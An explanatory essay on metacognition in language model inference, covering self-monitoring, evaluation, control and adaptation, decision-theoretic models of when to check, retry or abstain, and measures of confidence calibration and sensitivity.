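# Self-monitoring, self-evaluation, self-control and self-adaptation in language model inference

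## The four functions and where they could sit in text generation

Self-monitoring, self-evaluation, self-control and self-adaptation are four functions by which a system can regulate its own work while doing it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would perform them by keeping track of the text it is producing, judging whether the text is good enough, changing course when it is not, and using the result to guide what it does later. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce text. It comes after training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers.

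*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026), a position paper, sets out these four functions and groups them under metacognition, a term from psychology that roughly means thinking about one's own thinking. For example, a student notices that they are learning one chapter more slowly than the others and spends another hour on it. It is hard to ask whether a language model does anything comparable, and in which part of the model, without some idea of how it produces text.

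### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampling step picks one, usually one of the likelier, and appends it. The network then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the surrounding software cuts it off. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Ji and colleagues compress all this into one line:

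$$y \sim G(\cdot \mid x, c, h_t)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $c$ the context in which it arises, $h_t$ the relevant state of the system at time $t$, $G$ the model and $y$ the output. The sign $\sim$ means the output is drawn at random according to the probabilities $G$ assigns, so the same question can get different answers.

To produce each token, the network computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. When it produces later tokens, it can use the activations at earlier positions as well as the words themselves, so more information may carry forward within an answer than a reader can see in the text. But in the standard design, those activations depend only on the text so far and on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training that do not change during ordinary inference. Deleting a sentence from the text also removes whatever the network computed over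 that sentence.

Many current systems add a chain of thought and a harness. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. A model trained to write long ones, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), is called a reasoning model. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, but once it has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in generating every later token. A harness is the software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs tools such as a calculator, stores notes and determines when to stop. It can do things that a single pass of generation cannot, such as running the same question five times and comparing the answers, or saving a file that outlasts the session.

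### Object level and meta-level

John Flavell, an American developmental psychologist, established the term metacognition in a 1979 article. He used it to mean both knowledge about one's own thinking and control over it, as when someone thinks they should double-check a claim before accepting it as fact.

Most later work takes its vocabulary from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a framework for how people manage their own learning and remembering. It splits cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which takes the object level as its subject. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or end an action. The meta-level contains a working model of the object level, but not the reverse. The framework compares the two flows to a telephone handset, with monitoring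 as listening and control as speaking. Speaking into a telephone returns no information by itself, so a system that controls also needs monitoring as a separate component.

Nelson and Narens also drew some arrangements that lack this two-way relation. In the one they call "spylike", a component has information about the system but cannot control it. This often happens in language models, because a signal can be present in a system without anything depending on it.

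Their scheme has only monitoring and control, but their account of a student preparing for an exam includes something very like evaluation. The student sets a "norm of study", the degree of mastery wanted for an item, compares the current state with it, and keeps studying until the two match. The student chooses how to study from a stored library of strategies, each with an estimate of how fast it works. A system that revised those estimates after each exam would be adapting. The four functions are therefore mostly separate names for steps that the older scheme combined.

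One experiment they recount shows why the steps need separating. Nelson and a colleague, Leonesio, told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The students then recalled 49 percent. Their monitoring was poor, but it still determined when they stopped studying. Whether a signal exists, whether it is accurate and whether anything acts on it are therefore separate questions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes one way such a signal can be inaccurate. People often take the ease with which an answer comes to them as a sign that it is right, which can create an illusion of correctness when they reason in a hurry.

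### The four functions in order

Ji and colleagues arrange their functions in a sequence in which each depends on the one before. Monitoring gives the system information about the generation, such as uncertainty or disagreement between two attempts. Evaluation interprets that information, for instance by treating the disagreement as a sign of error. Control changes what the system does next, so it may resample, look something up, call a tool, revise, or decline to answer. Adaptation uses the results to change later behavior, through memory or a changed strategy.

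They count tracking a condition as metacognitive only if the result is available for later evaluation or control; otherwise it is an isolated diagnostic. If a model ends each answer with a score such as "confidence: 80%", the score doesn't qualify when nothing reads it, but it does when a harness reads it and reruns every answer below 60 percent. Whether a signal counts as monitoring therefore depends on the system around it as well as on the signal itself. The word "available" leaves room for dispute, since anything printed in the text is technically available when the model generates later tokens. A stricter test is whether the later text would have been different without the signal.

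In their notation, the system first produces some intermediate material $u$: a line of reasoning, a set of sampled answers, an uncertainty estimate, a retrieved document. What happens next is a chain:

$$u \xrightarrow{M,V} z \xrightarrow{\pi} a \xrightarrow{A} h_{t+1}$$

Monitoring $M$ and evaluation $V$ turn the raw material $u$ into a signal $z$, an interpreted assessment of how the generation is going. A policy $\pi$, a rule or disposition that links signals to actions, turns $z$ into an action $a$. Adaptation $A$ carries the effect of the action into the later state $h_{t+1}$, from which the next round starts. Ji and colleagues treat adaptation as present only in "stronger cases".

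The chain can fail because the signal is invalid, as with the students who felt sure and were wrong, or because the policy is bad even though the signal is valid. In the second case, a system might correctly detect a problem and then rewrite the wrong line. Regulation, under this notation, doesn't have to involve long deliberation. A policy that answers immediately when the signal is favorable also counts, and it saves effort.

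Ji and colleagues also define the point at which regulation should end, which they call the self-governing horizon. In simplified notation:

$$m^* = \min\{k : y_{t+k} \text{ meets } g \text{ within } L\}$$

In words, $m^*$ is the smallest number of further steps after which the output is good enough for the goal $g$ within the situation's limits $L$, such as a budget or the evidence an answer requires. For a sum, that would be the first revision with the right total that stays within the budget. The definition doesn't give the system a way to know when it has reached this point, so the system has to estimate it from $z$. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a poor critique or an unstable check can move the system further away. They add that another pass contributes only when it changes the system's estimate of what remains to be done, and is otherwise just resampling or rewriting. Rational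 metareasoning, an older line of work in computer science, treats the decision to stop as a trade-off between the resources that more computation would use and its expected value.

### One arithmetic problem, three locations

The scheme does not specify whether the functions sit inside the network, in the text the model writes, or in the harness. An example illustrates the difference. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils, throws away 48 broken ones and divides the rest equally among 8 classes. The correct steps are 17 × 24 = 408, then 408 − 48 = 360, then 360 ÷ 8 = 45. Suppose the model writes 398 as the result of the multiplication. The subtraction then gives 350 and the division 43.75.

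All of that, including the slip, is object-level work. The table gives one form each function could take in each location. The network column is hypothetical and describes what researchers would have to find, not how a particular model does arithmetic.

| Function | Inside the network (hypothetical) | In the written text | In the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Activations at "398" carry a trace of how unsure the multiplication was, in a form that later computation can read | "43.75 pencils per class. That is not a whole number." | Software runs the problem five times and records 45, 45, 43.75, 45, 45 |
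| Evaluation | A further internal state marks the result as probably wrong, whether or not the text mentions it | "Pencils come whole, so one of the steps above is probably wrong." | A rule treats anything short of five matching answers as unreliable |
| Control | That state lowers the probability of ending the answer and raises the probability of recalculating | "17 × 24 is 340 + 68, which is 408." The model then writes 360 and 45 | Software sends each step to a calculator, or returns the majority answer |
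| Adaptation | Activations computed over the corrected slip change how the network handles the next multiplication in the session | "For the remaining problems, split each product into tens and units." | Software saves that advice to a file and adds it to the prompt a week later |

In the text column, the written working is $u$, the sentence about a wrong step is $z$, the recalculation is $a$, and the transcript, including the correction and advice, is part of the new state $h_{t+1}$.

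In the monitoring row, uncertainty counts as monitored only when a further process reads it. Suppose, treating each number as one token for simplicity, that the network gave 398 a probability of 50 percent and 408 a probability of 45 percent. That split is uncertainty, but it is part of doing the sum. A harness with access to the probabilities can easily read it, but whether anything later in the network does is an empirical question. Fluency is another problem, because a network may assign a high probability to a familiar-looking number for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct.

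Sampling can also introduce an error in a way that has no obvious human counterpart. The network might have assigned 408 a higher probability than 398, and the random draw might still have selected 398. In the next round the network processes text that contains 398, and a mismatch between that number and a recomputed one could, in principle, serve as an error signal.

The text column needs care too, because the network produces every word in it. Placing a function "in the text" means claiming that the written words carry the information from one step to the next. One can test this by removing the sentence "one of the steps above is probably wrong", letting the model continue, and seeing whether it still recalculates. If it does, the sentence only described a change of course that another part of the process had already determined. Conversely, a model can produce reflection, which is text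 that re-examines earlier text, without any effective control. For example, it may write that it should double-check, produce a paragraph that looks like checking, and arrive at 43.75 again.

The equivalent test for the harness is to run the model without the software. In the five-run example, no single run contains any monitoring. Each run solves the problem, and only the program that collects the results compares them, so the combined system regulates itself even though the model may not.

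How long an effect can last varies more across the three locations for adaptation than for the other functions. With fixed weights, a change inside the network lasts only while the text that produced it remains in the context, and the advice written at the end of the transcript has the same limit. The saved file can outlast the context, but it takes effect only when it is loaded back in as text, which the network then has to process and may ignore. Further training on records of past sessions could make a change permanent in the weights, but this would no longer be inference.

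### Other divisions, and no agreed definition

Ji and colleagues' four functions are one proposal among several. Education research often uses a division from the psychologist Ann Brown, who split the regulation of thinking into planning, monitoring and evaluation. ASCB's *Definitions, Underpinnings, and Benefits*, a guide for science teachers, uses a similar framework, in which students monitor how well they have acquired the material, adjust their strategies, and afterwards evaluate the quality of their exam preparation. Brown's cycle differs from the four functions in two ways that matter for language models. It includes planning, which happens before there is any work to monitor and is not a separate function for Ji and colleagues. Its evaluation step also largely judges finished work, whereas Ji and colleagues place evaluation in the middle of the process, where it triggers the next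 action. Some prompting schemes for language models follow Brown's cycle, so a word such as "evaluation" can name different steps in different papers.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists metacognition as one of ten faculties on which to compare AI systems with people, and divides it into knowledge, monitoring and control. Metacognitive knowledge is lasting knowledge about oneself, for example that one tends to make mistakes in two-digit multiplication. Burnell and colleagues concede that it could be a special case of knowledge about the world. Monitoring includes calibrated confidence and noticing errors, so it covers much of what Ji and colleagues call evaluation. Adaptation is not a separate part of metacognition. Choosing a learning strategy falls under control, and learning is another of the ten faculties.

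A deeper difference concerns where the functions sit. Burnell and colleagues deliberately score what a system accomplishes and take no position on how it does so. They would also test the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and because a bare model behaves differently from the one people use. This is sensible for comparing products, but it means that a model could earn a better metacognition score because an engineer wrote a better harness. Burnell and colleagues admit that this is awkward and liken it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Such a score can't be used to distinguish between the columns of the pencil table.

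In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey, Liu, Gani and colleagues found neither a clear account of what "metacognition" means for language models nor a consensus on its use. Some of the researchers they cite define it as the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations, which ties it to the network. Others use the word for an assessment of whether the model knows something. Another definition, of "meta-reflection", requires a model to switch strategy when the task changes and so maintain performance that would otherwise have fallen. The switch must also leave observable signs. Many papers apply "metacognition" to any loop in which a model reviews and revises its output, a usage that Liu and colleagues consider only loosely connected to the psychological concept. They use the term broadly to cover all of this work.

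The disagreement has practical consequences. Liu and colleagues describe a tension between studies that report reflective behavior reminiscent of metacognition and studies that find models far from giving effective confidence judgments. Some of that tension is probably real, but some may arise only because the studies measured different functions, since a model could revise its answers well and still report its confidence badly.

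### Does the vocabulary treat models as people?

Ji and colleagues use terms such as "self-monitoring" and "self-control" functionally, to describe whether a system organizes information about its own states, outputs and trajectories so as to regulate what it generates later. They don't claim that the system has conscious introspection or human-like access to mental states. The distinction matters because a reader who learns that a model "doubted its answer" will tend to picture a feeling of doubt. The regulation also doesn't have to happen inside one model, and may be "internal, scaffolded, or distributed" across models, tools, users and organizations. Liu and colleagues similarly note that consciousness is not necessarily a prerequisite for metacognition.

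This seems an adequate answer to the worry about consciousness, but it leaves other questions open, including how little a system must do to qualify. A script that reruns a model until its output is valid code uses information about the system's output to manage later generation, and it is hard to see what would exclude it on a purely functional reading. Nelson and Narens also required the meta-level to contain a model of the process it controls, but the working definition from Ji and colleagues does not include that requirement.

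It is also unclear what "self" refers to in the four names. If regulation can spread across users and organizations, an editor who sends a draft back to the model is part of the system that corrects itself. That definition may suit someone designing a workflow, but for someone who wants to know what a model can do alone, it counts the editor's judgment as the model's. Anyone making a claim about one of the four functions therefore needs to specify where in the system it is carried out.

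Finally, Liu and colleagues report an unresolved dispute over whether models engage in metacognitive processes or superficially simulate them. Training data contain many examples of people catching their own mistakes, and a model can reproduce the phrasing without detecting a mistake. The functional reply does not establish which is happening in a given case. Nelson and Narens faced a related problem with human introspection, and their answer carries over reasonably well. They compared introspection to a telescope, which an astronomer may trust as a clear view of the stars but a student of optics examines for what it transmits and distorts. They took the second attitude and treated people's reports about themselves as data to be explained. On that approach, "I may have made a mistake in the first step" is behavior, and researchers can measure how often it accompanies an actual mistake and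 whether the rest of the answer depends on it. If a model writes the sentence as often when its sums are correct as when they are wrong, the sentence gives no information about whether a sum is correct.

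## When checking one's own work pays: formal models

A warning such as "I may have made a mistake in the first step" can be informative but not worth acting on, because checking takes time and tokens, and a bad check can reject a correct answer. Three small mathematical models describe when a system should keep computing, when it should answer at all, and when it should retry a step that a check has rejected. All three are models of self-control, because they take the quality of a signal as given and derive what the system should do with it.

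### The value of one more computation

Rational metareasoning, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990, puts the trade-off behind stopping into a formula. The benefit of a computation is indirect, because it only helps if it leads to a better choice. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation $k$ as

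$$\text{VOC}(k,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\text{cost}(k)$$

Here $b$ stands for the system's current estimates, $b'$ for its estimates after the computation, $a$ for an action such as giving a particular answer, and $U$ for the payoff of that action. The formula takes the payoff expected from the best choice after the computation, averaged over the computation's possible results, and subtracts both the payoff expected from the best choice now and the cost of computing. When no computation has a positive value, the system should stop computing and act.

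In the pencil problem, the system might give 45 a probability of 70 percent and 43.75 the other 30, with a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can rework the sum by a separate method that picks the right one of the two answers 90 percent of the time. Following that method raises its chance of being right from 0.70 to 0.90, so the check is worth running if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 0.20. If the system instead starts at 95 percent for 45, a check that contradicts 45 only lowers that probability to about 68 percent. The system will answer 45 whatever the check shows, so the check is worth nothing, and running it is a loss if it reduces the payoff at all. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists both reasons a computation can be pointless, which are that it takes more time than the gain justifies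 or that it cannot make a difference.

Checking can be worthwhile even in the 95 percent case if a second check can follow the first. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a definition that also counts the best computations that could follow, minus their costs. If the first check contradicts 45, the probability that 45 is correct falls to 68 percent, well below the method's 90, so a second check becomes worth running. This happens in 14 percent of cases, and a second, independent check then adds about 0.22. The two-stage plan is therefore worth about 0.031 before costs. At 0.01 per check, its average cost is 0.0114, so the plan is worthwhile, but a rule that looks only one step ahead would stop too early.

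Planning further ahead makes the value of more computation harder to compute. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none when the underlying reasoner is good, because both reach the same solution but the reasoner alone uses less computation. A moderate amount of metareasoning can do better than either. A practical system therefore needs to estimate the benefit of more computation without using much computation to do so.

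One way to get such an estimate is to train the model to make it. De Sabbata and colleagues had two Llama models write several chains of thought per question. They scored each chain by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token, and trained the models on the chains that scored above average for their question. The trained models wrote 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than the same models trained with STaR, a method that keeps any chain leading to a correct answer, and their average accuracy was slightly higher. They also wrote less on questions that the original model could answer without any reasoning, so they seem to have learned something about difficulty as well as brevity. But the score requires the correct answer, so a model can't compute it at inference. The models learned to stop early where more text rarely helped, and the experiment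 doesn't test whether they use any internal evaluation to do so.

### Answering or abstaining

A system may also be able to decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $c$ and an abstention earns 0. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is positive exactly when $p > c/(1+c)$. The threshold is 0.5 when $c$ is 1, 0.75 when $c$ is 3, and 0.9 when $c$ is 9. A system that is 70 percent likely to be right should therefore answer when $c$ is 1, since answering would gain 0.4 on average, and abstain when $c$ is 3, since answering would lose 0.2 on average.

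When $c$ is 0, the threshold is 0, and even a wild guess is never worse than abstaining. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that most benchmarks don't reward abstaining. Tuning a model to score well on them therefore doesn't encourage it to abstain.

The rule's gain depends on how well the system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of getting each of 60 questions right and a 30 percent chance on each of another 40. With $c$ at 1, answering everything earns 66 − 34 = 32 points on average, and answering only the 60 earns 54 − 6 = 48. A system that knew only its overall accuracy of 66 percent would answer everything, because 66 percent is above the threshold of 50 percent, and so would miss the 16 points gained by separating the two groups.

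Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, also matters but is easier to fix. If answers marked "90 percent" are right only 60 percent of the time and $c$ is 3, the system will give those answers and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. The operator can measure how often they are right and raise the cutoff. But if the system marks every answer "90 percent", no cutoff can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

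Abstention in real models doesn't always follow $p$. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, refused most direct questions about thinly documented facts, on which its accuracy was near zero. They think the refusals were probably a deliberate choice in its later training. But the model did not refuse when asked to confirm or deny a proposed answer.

The option to abstain also changes the value of a check. With $c$ at 3, the system that is 70 percent sure of 45 should abstain and score 0. After the 90 percent reliable check, the answer it favors has a probability of either 0.95 or 0.79, both above the threshold. The system can then answer every time and score 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. The check therefore adds 0.6, compared with 0.2 when wrong answers carried no penalty.

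### Proposing and checking steps

In a long solution, one wrong step can also spoil everything after it. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied this problem in very small networks (1 to 16 million parameters) that they trained to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles step by step. The network proposes a step and then labels it right or wrong. If the label is "wrong", a simple program around the network discards the step and restores the problem to its state before that step, and the network tries again. The network therefore does the evaluation, and the program does part of the control.

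Let $m$ be the probability that a proposed step is right, $r$ the probability that the checker rejects a right step, and $w$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. (The formal definitions in the paper don't quite match its formulas, which need $r$ and $w$ to be conditional rates, as here.) An attempt produces an accepted right step with probability $m(1-r)$ and an accepted wrong step with probability $(1-m)w$. Otherwise the checker rejects it, which has probability

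$$\alpha = mr + (1-m)(1-w)$$

A rejection puts the system back where it started. The probability that the step that finally gets through is right is therefore $m(1-r)$ for success at the first attempt, plus $\alpha\, m(1-r)$ for success at the second, and so on. The series sums to $m(1-r)/(1-\alpha)$, which is

$$A = \frac{m(1-r)}{m(1-r)+(1-m)w}$$

Checking helps when $A > m$. Dividing both sides by $m$ and multiplying out gives $1-r > m(1-r)+(1-m)w$, which simplifies to $1-r > w$, or

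$$r + w < 1$$

The checker helps as long as it accepts right steps more often than wrong ones, and how much it helps depends on the ratio of those two rates, $(1-r)/w$. The odds that an accepted step is right are the original odds, $m/(1-m)$, multiplied by this ratio. With $m=0.8$, $r=0.3$ and $w=0.2$, the original odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 3.5, so the new odds are 14 to 1 and the accuracy per step is 14/15, or 0.933. A ten-step solution is right only if every step is right, so its accuracy is the per-step accuracy to the tenth power.

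| Checker, with $m=0.8$ | Accuracy per step | Accuracy over ten steps | Average attempts for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.11 | 10 |
| $r=0.3$, $w=0.2$ | 0.933 | 0.50 | 16.7 |
| $r=0.1$, $w=0.7$ | 0.837 | 0.17 | 11.6 |
| $r=0.3$, $w=0.8$ | 0.778 | 0.08 | 13.9 |
| $r=0.9$, $w=0$ | 1 | 1 | 125 |

The checker with $w=0.7$ is poor but still helps a little. The one with $w=0.8$ has $r+w=1.1$ and gives worse results than no checking. The checker in the last row rejects nine out of ten right steps but accepts no wrong ones, so it reaches perfect accuracy after an enormous number of attempts. Yu and colleagues conclude that with a limited budget, a high $r$ does more damage than a high $w$. They use this to explain why $r fell but $w$ rose when they trained the networks further by reinforcement learning, which means the checkers had mostly become more lenient.

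In the experiments, retrying rejected steps raised accuracy on the harder problems for most of the networks. The exceptions were among the smallest networks, and a high $r$ held one of them back.

Some mistakes only become apparent later. Yu and colleagues also analyzed a version in which the system gives up on a step after a fixed number of rejections and returns to the previous one. On long problems, going back helps if the checker rejects steps more often after an earlier mistake than on a sound path and the system gets enough attempts. With $r=0.3$ and $w=0.2$, the checker rejects 40 percent of steps on a sound path. If it rejects 80 percent after a mistake and the system allows four attempts per step, their formulas give a ten-step accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.50 without going back. In practice, going back helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board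 often breaks a visible rule, such as by having two 7s in the same row, whereas a wrong running total looks like any other number.

### When errors repeat

The formula for $A$ assumes that every retry is an independent sample with the same probability of being correct. That is reasonable if errors come from sampling. If 398 was a sampling error, the network will probably get the multiplication right on the second try and has a fair chance of detecting the mistake. But if the network has learned something false, the retry will tend to repeat the error and the check will tend to miss it, because the same weights produce both.

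Checking helps less when errors cluster on certain steps, even if the checker is no worse. Suppose a system is always right on three quarters of its steps and right only 20 percent of the time on the rest. The average $m$ is still 0.8, and $r$ and $w$ can stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Retrying raises accuracy on the difficult steps from 0.20 to 0.47. Overall accuracy per step is then 0.87 rather than 0.933, and ten steps drawn from this mixture all succeed 24 percent of the time rather than 50 percent. If the checker also shares the system's misconceptions, so that $w$ is 0.8 on the difficult steps, overall accuracy is 0.795, slightly below the 0.8 achieved without checking.

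Yu and colleagues also consider retries that get worse, reasoning that the network probably hasn't properly learned a step it has already failed several times. For this case they derive only a sufficient condition, which is much stricter. With $m=0.8$ and $w$ never above 0.2, it guarantees a benefit only if $r$ on the first attempt is below a threshold of at most 0.16, compared with 0.8 in the simple model. Checking may still help above that threshold, but their proof doesn't cover it.

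The setup also differs from an ordinary chain of thought in that the program erases failed attempts. A language model that writes "that's wrong, let me redo it" still has the wrong step in its context. That step could steer the retry away from the error or back toward it, and in either case $m$ changes between attempts in a way the formula doesn't cover.

Davidson and colleagues measured a related overlap between two models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for past closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time, but they failed on the same questions at more than twice the rate expected by chance. Some of that overlap may come from dates that are harder for any model. I would be surprised if the overlap within a single model were smaller, but this comparison didn't measure it.

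The algebra shows that a weak checker can still be useful, but it doesn't give the values of $r$ and $w$ for a real system. Those have to be measured on the errors the system itself makes, because a checker that easily spots one kind of wrong answer may miss another.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The hope that $w$ will be low often rests on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding it. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid takes one look at each row, column and block, while solving a large one can take a very long search. But the theory behind this concerns how the work grows with the size of the puzzle. It doesn't guarantee that a particular network can do even the easy check.

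Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether models can exploit the difference. They drew 128 answers per question from a model, had the same model judge each answer once, and kept the ones that passed. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For a single question and a plain accept-or-reject judgment, this equals $A - m$, or 0.133 in the example with $r=0.3$ and $w=0.2$.

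On Sudoku puzzles of 4 by 4 cells, only the largest models gained. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 went from about 9 to about 26 percent, while the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size, even though the largest version answered 41 percent correctly. Song and colleagues argue that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so judging the answer adds little. These were open models from 2024 and earlier, without the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so gains may appear at different sizes in current systems.

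Two of their other findings bear on $w$. When the models rated their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common rating was 10 for every model, as expected from a lenient checker. For a fixed checker, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers got stronger, because a better model's remaining errors are harder to detect. So $m$ and $w$ aren't independent, and one can get worse as the other improves.

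Davidson and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the earlier ones sooner than the ability to confirm them.

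The two results probably differ because of where the candidate answers came from. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied one right and one wrong candidate. In Davidson and colleagues' test on NBA basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score about half the time. It accepted 80 percent of the correct candidates and rejected 88 percent of the incorrect ones, so $r$ is 0.20 and $w$ is 0.12. With $m=0.5$, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.87. I wouldn't expect GPT 5.4 to reach that by checking itself, because the 0.12 describes wrong scores that the testers chose, and the model's own wrong scores are the ones it already treats as likely. Retrying is also unlikely to produce a score that the model never learned. More reasoning didn't close the gap either. At higher effort settings, GPT 5.4 was about as accurate at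 producing answers, and it accepted more of both the right and the wrong candidates.

Models are particularly bad at rejecting near misses. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were significantly worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model's own mistakes about the chart are more likely to be near misses, which would make $w$ higher in self-checking than in a test with random wrong answers.

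## Confidence reports: does a model know when it is right?

The abstention rule and the value of a check both depend on the probability that the current answer is right. A real system has to estimate that probability, and researchers commonly get an estimate from a language model in four ways. Each measures something different, and an estimate can be good in one respect and useless in another.

### Four ways to get a number

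Software can read the probabilities that the network assigned to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, these are the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For an open answer of $L$ tokens, a common score is the average log-probability

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ is a token and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 score −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. The score measures how expected the wording was. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes it as a measure of fluency. A chain of thought can inflate it. Once the model in the pencil example has written "350 ÷ 8 = 43.75", it will probably repeat 43.75 as its final answer with a probability near 1, even though the slip that led there was close to a coin toss.

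Agreement among samples avoids some of this. The software that runs the model, called the harness, sends it the same question ten times, and if seven answers match, the confidence is 70 percent. This measures how stable the answer is, so it catches sampling errors but not learned ones, which repeat. In their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, the cognitive scientists Steyvers and Peters (2025) compare this to a psychological theory that people feel certain when the candidate answers they generate internally agree with each other. With a language model, though, the harness compares the answers.

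The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as from 0 to 100, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This works on commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, and it puts the estimate into the text, where it could affect later tokens. But the model produces the number as it produces any other text, so the number may depend on which numbers people usually write, not only on the answer.

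In the last method, the model answers a question and is then prompted to say whether its answer is true. Software compares the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" as the reply. Of the four methods, this is the closest to an explicit evaluation, although the model evaluates the answer only because it is prompted to. It may also judge the answer as it would anyone else's, by solving the problem again.

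Steyvers and Peters trace this method to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early and fairly optimistic study. They say it found that models could distinguish questions they would get right from ones they would get wrong, and that larger models did this better. Later findings have been mixed, and Steyvers and Peters think this is partly because methods vary. They report that token-based measures tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence scores models state. A model's output probabilities can therefore contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out.

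### Equal calibration, different sensitivity

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An ECE of 0 means that the stated percentages are right on average.

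Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It needs another measure, usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

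Two invented models show how far the measures can diverge. Both answer the same ten questions and get the same six right.

| Questions | Both models' answers | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Right | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 20% |
| 7–10 | Wrong | 60% | 20% |

Model A reports 60 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Model B is right on all five answers it reports with 100 percent confidence and on one of the five it reports with 20 percent. Both models have an ECE of 0, but model A's AUROC is 0.5 and model B's is 0.92. Model B's six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in the other four, which each count as half, so the AUROC is 22/24.

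If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, model A should abstain every time and score 0. Model B should answer the first five questions and score 5. If model B's stated confidences had instead been 99 and 80 percent, its AUROC would be the same but its ECE would rise to about 0.31. Relabeling the confidences would correct the ECE, but it couldn't help model A. Real models are usually somewhere between the two. In one multiple-choice test that Steyvers and Peters show, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 and was overconfident.

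### Correcting for skill at the task

AUROC has a weakness too, because it can rise when a system simply gets better at the task. Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory. In a typical experiment, a person says whether a faint light appeared on the left or the right and then rates their confidence. The theory assumes that each side produces internal evidence scattered in a bell curve. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

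$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the proportion of left lights the person calls "left", $F$ is the proportion of right lights they call "left", and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. With $H=0.84$ and $F=0.16$, $d'$ is about 2.

An ideal observer in this theory picks the side that the evidence favors and is more confident the further the evidence is from the midpoint. When $d'$ rises from 1 to 2, the observer's accuracy rises from 69 to 84 percent and its AUROC from about 0.66 to 0.80. The observer judges its own answers the same way in both cases, so AUROC rises only because it can better tell the two sides apart.

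Meta-$d'$ corrects for this. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, define it as the $d'$ one would expect from the confidence ratings alone if an ideal observer had produced them. Metacognitive efficiency is then the M-ratio:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Someone with a $d'$ of 2 and a meta-$d'$ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, so their confidence contains less information than their choices. A ratio of 1 means no information was lost. A ratio above 1 means confidence uses information the choice didn't, such as a slip the person noticed just after choosing.

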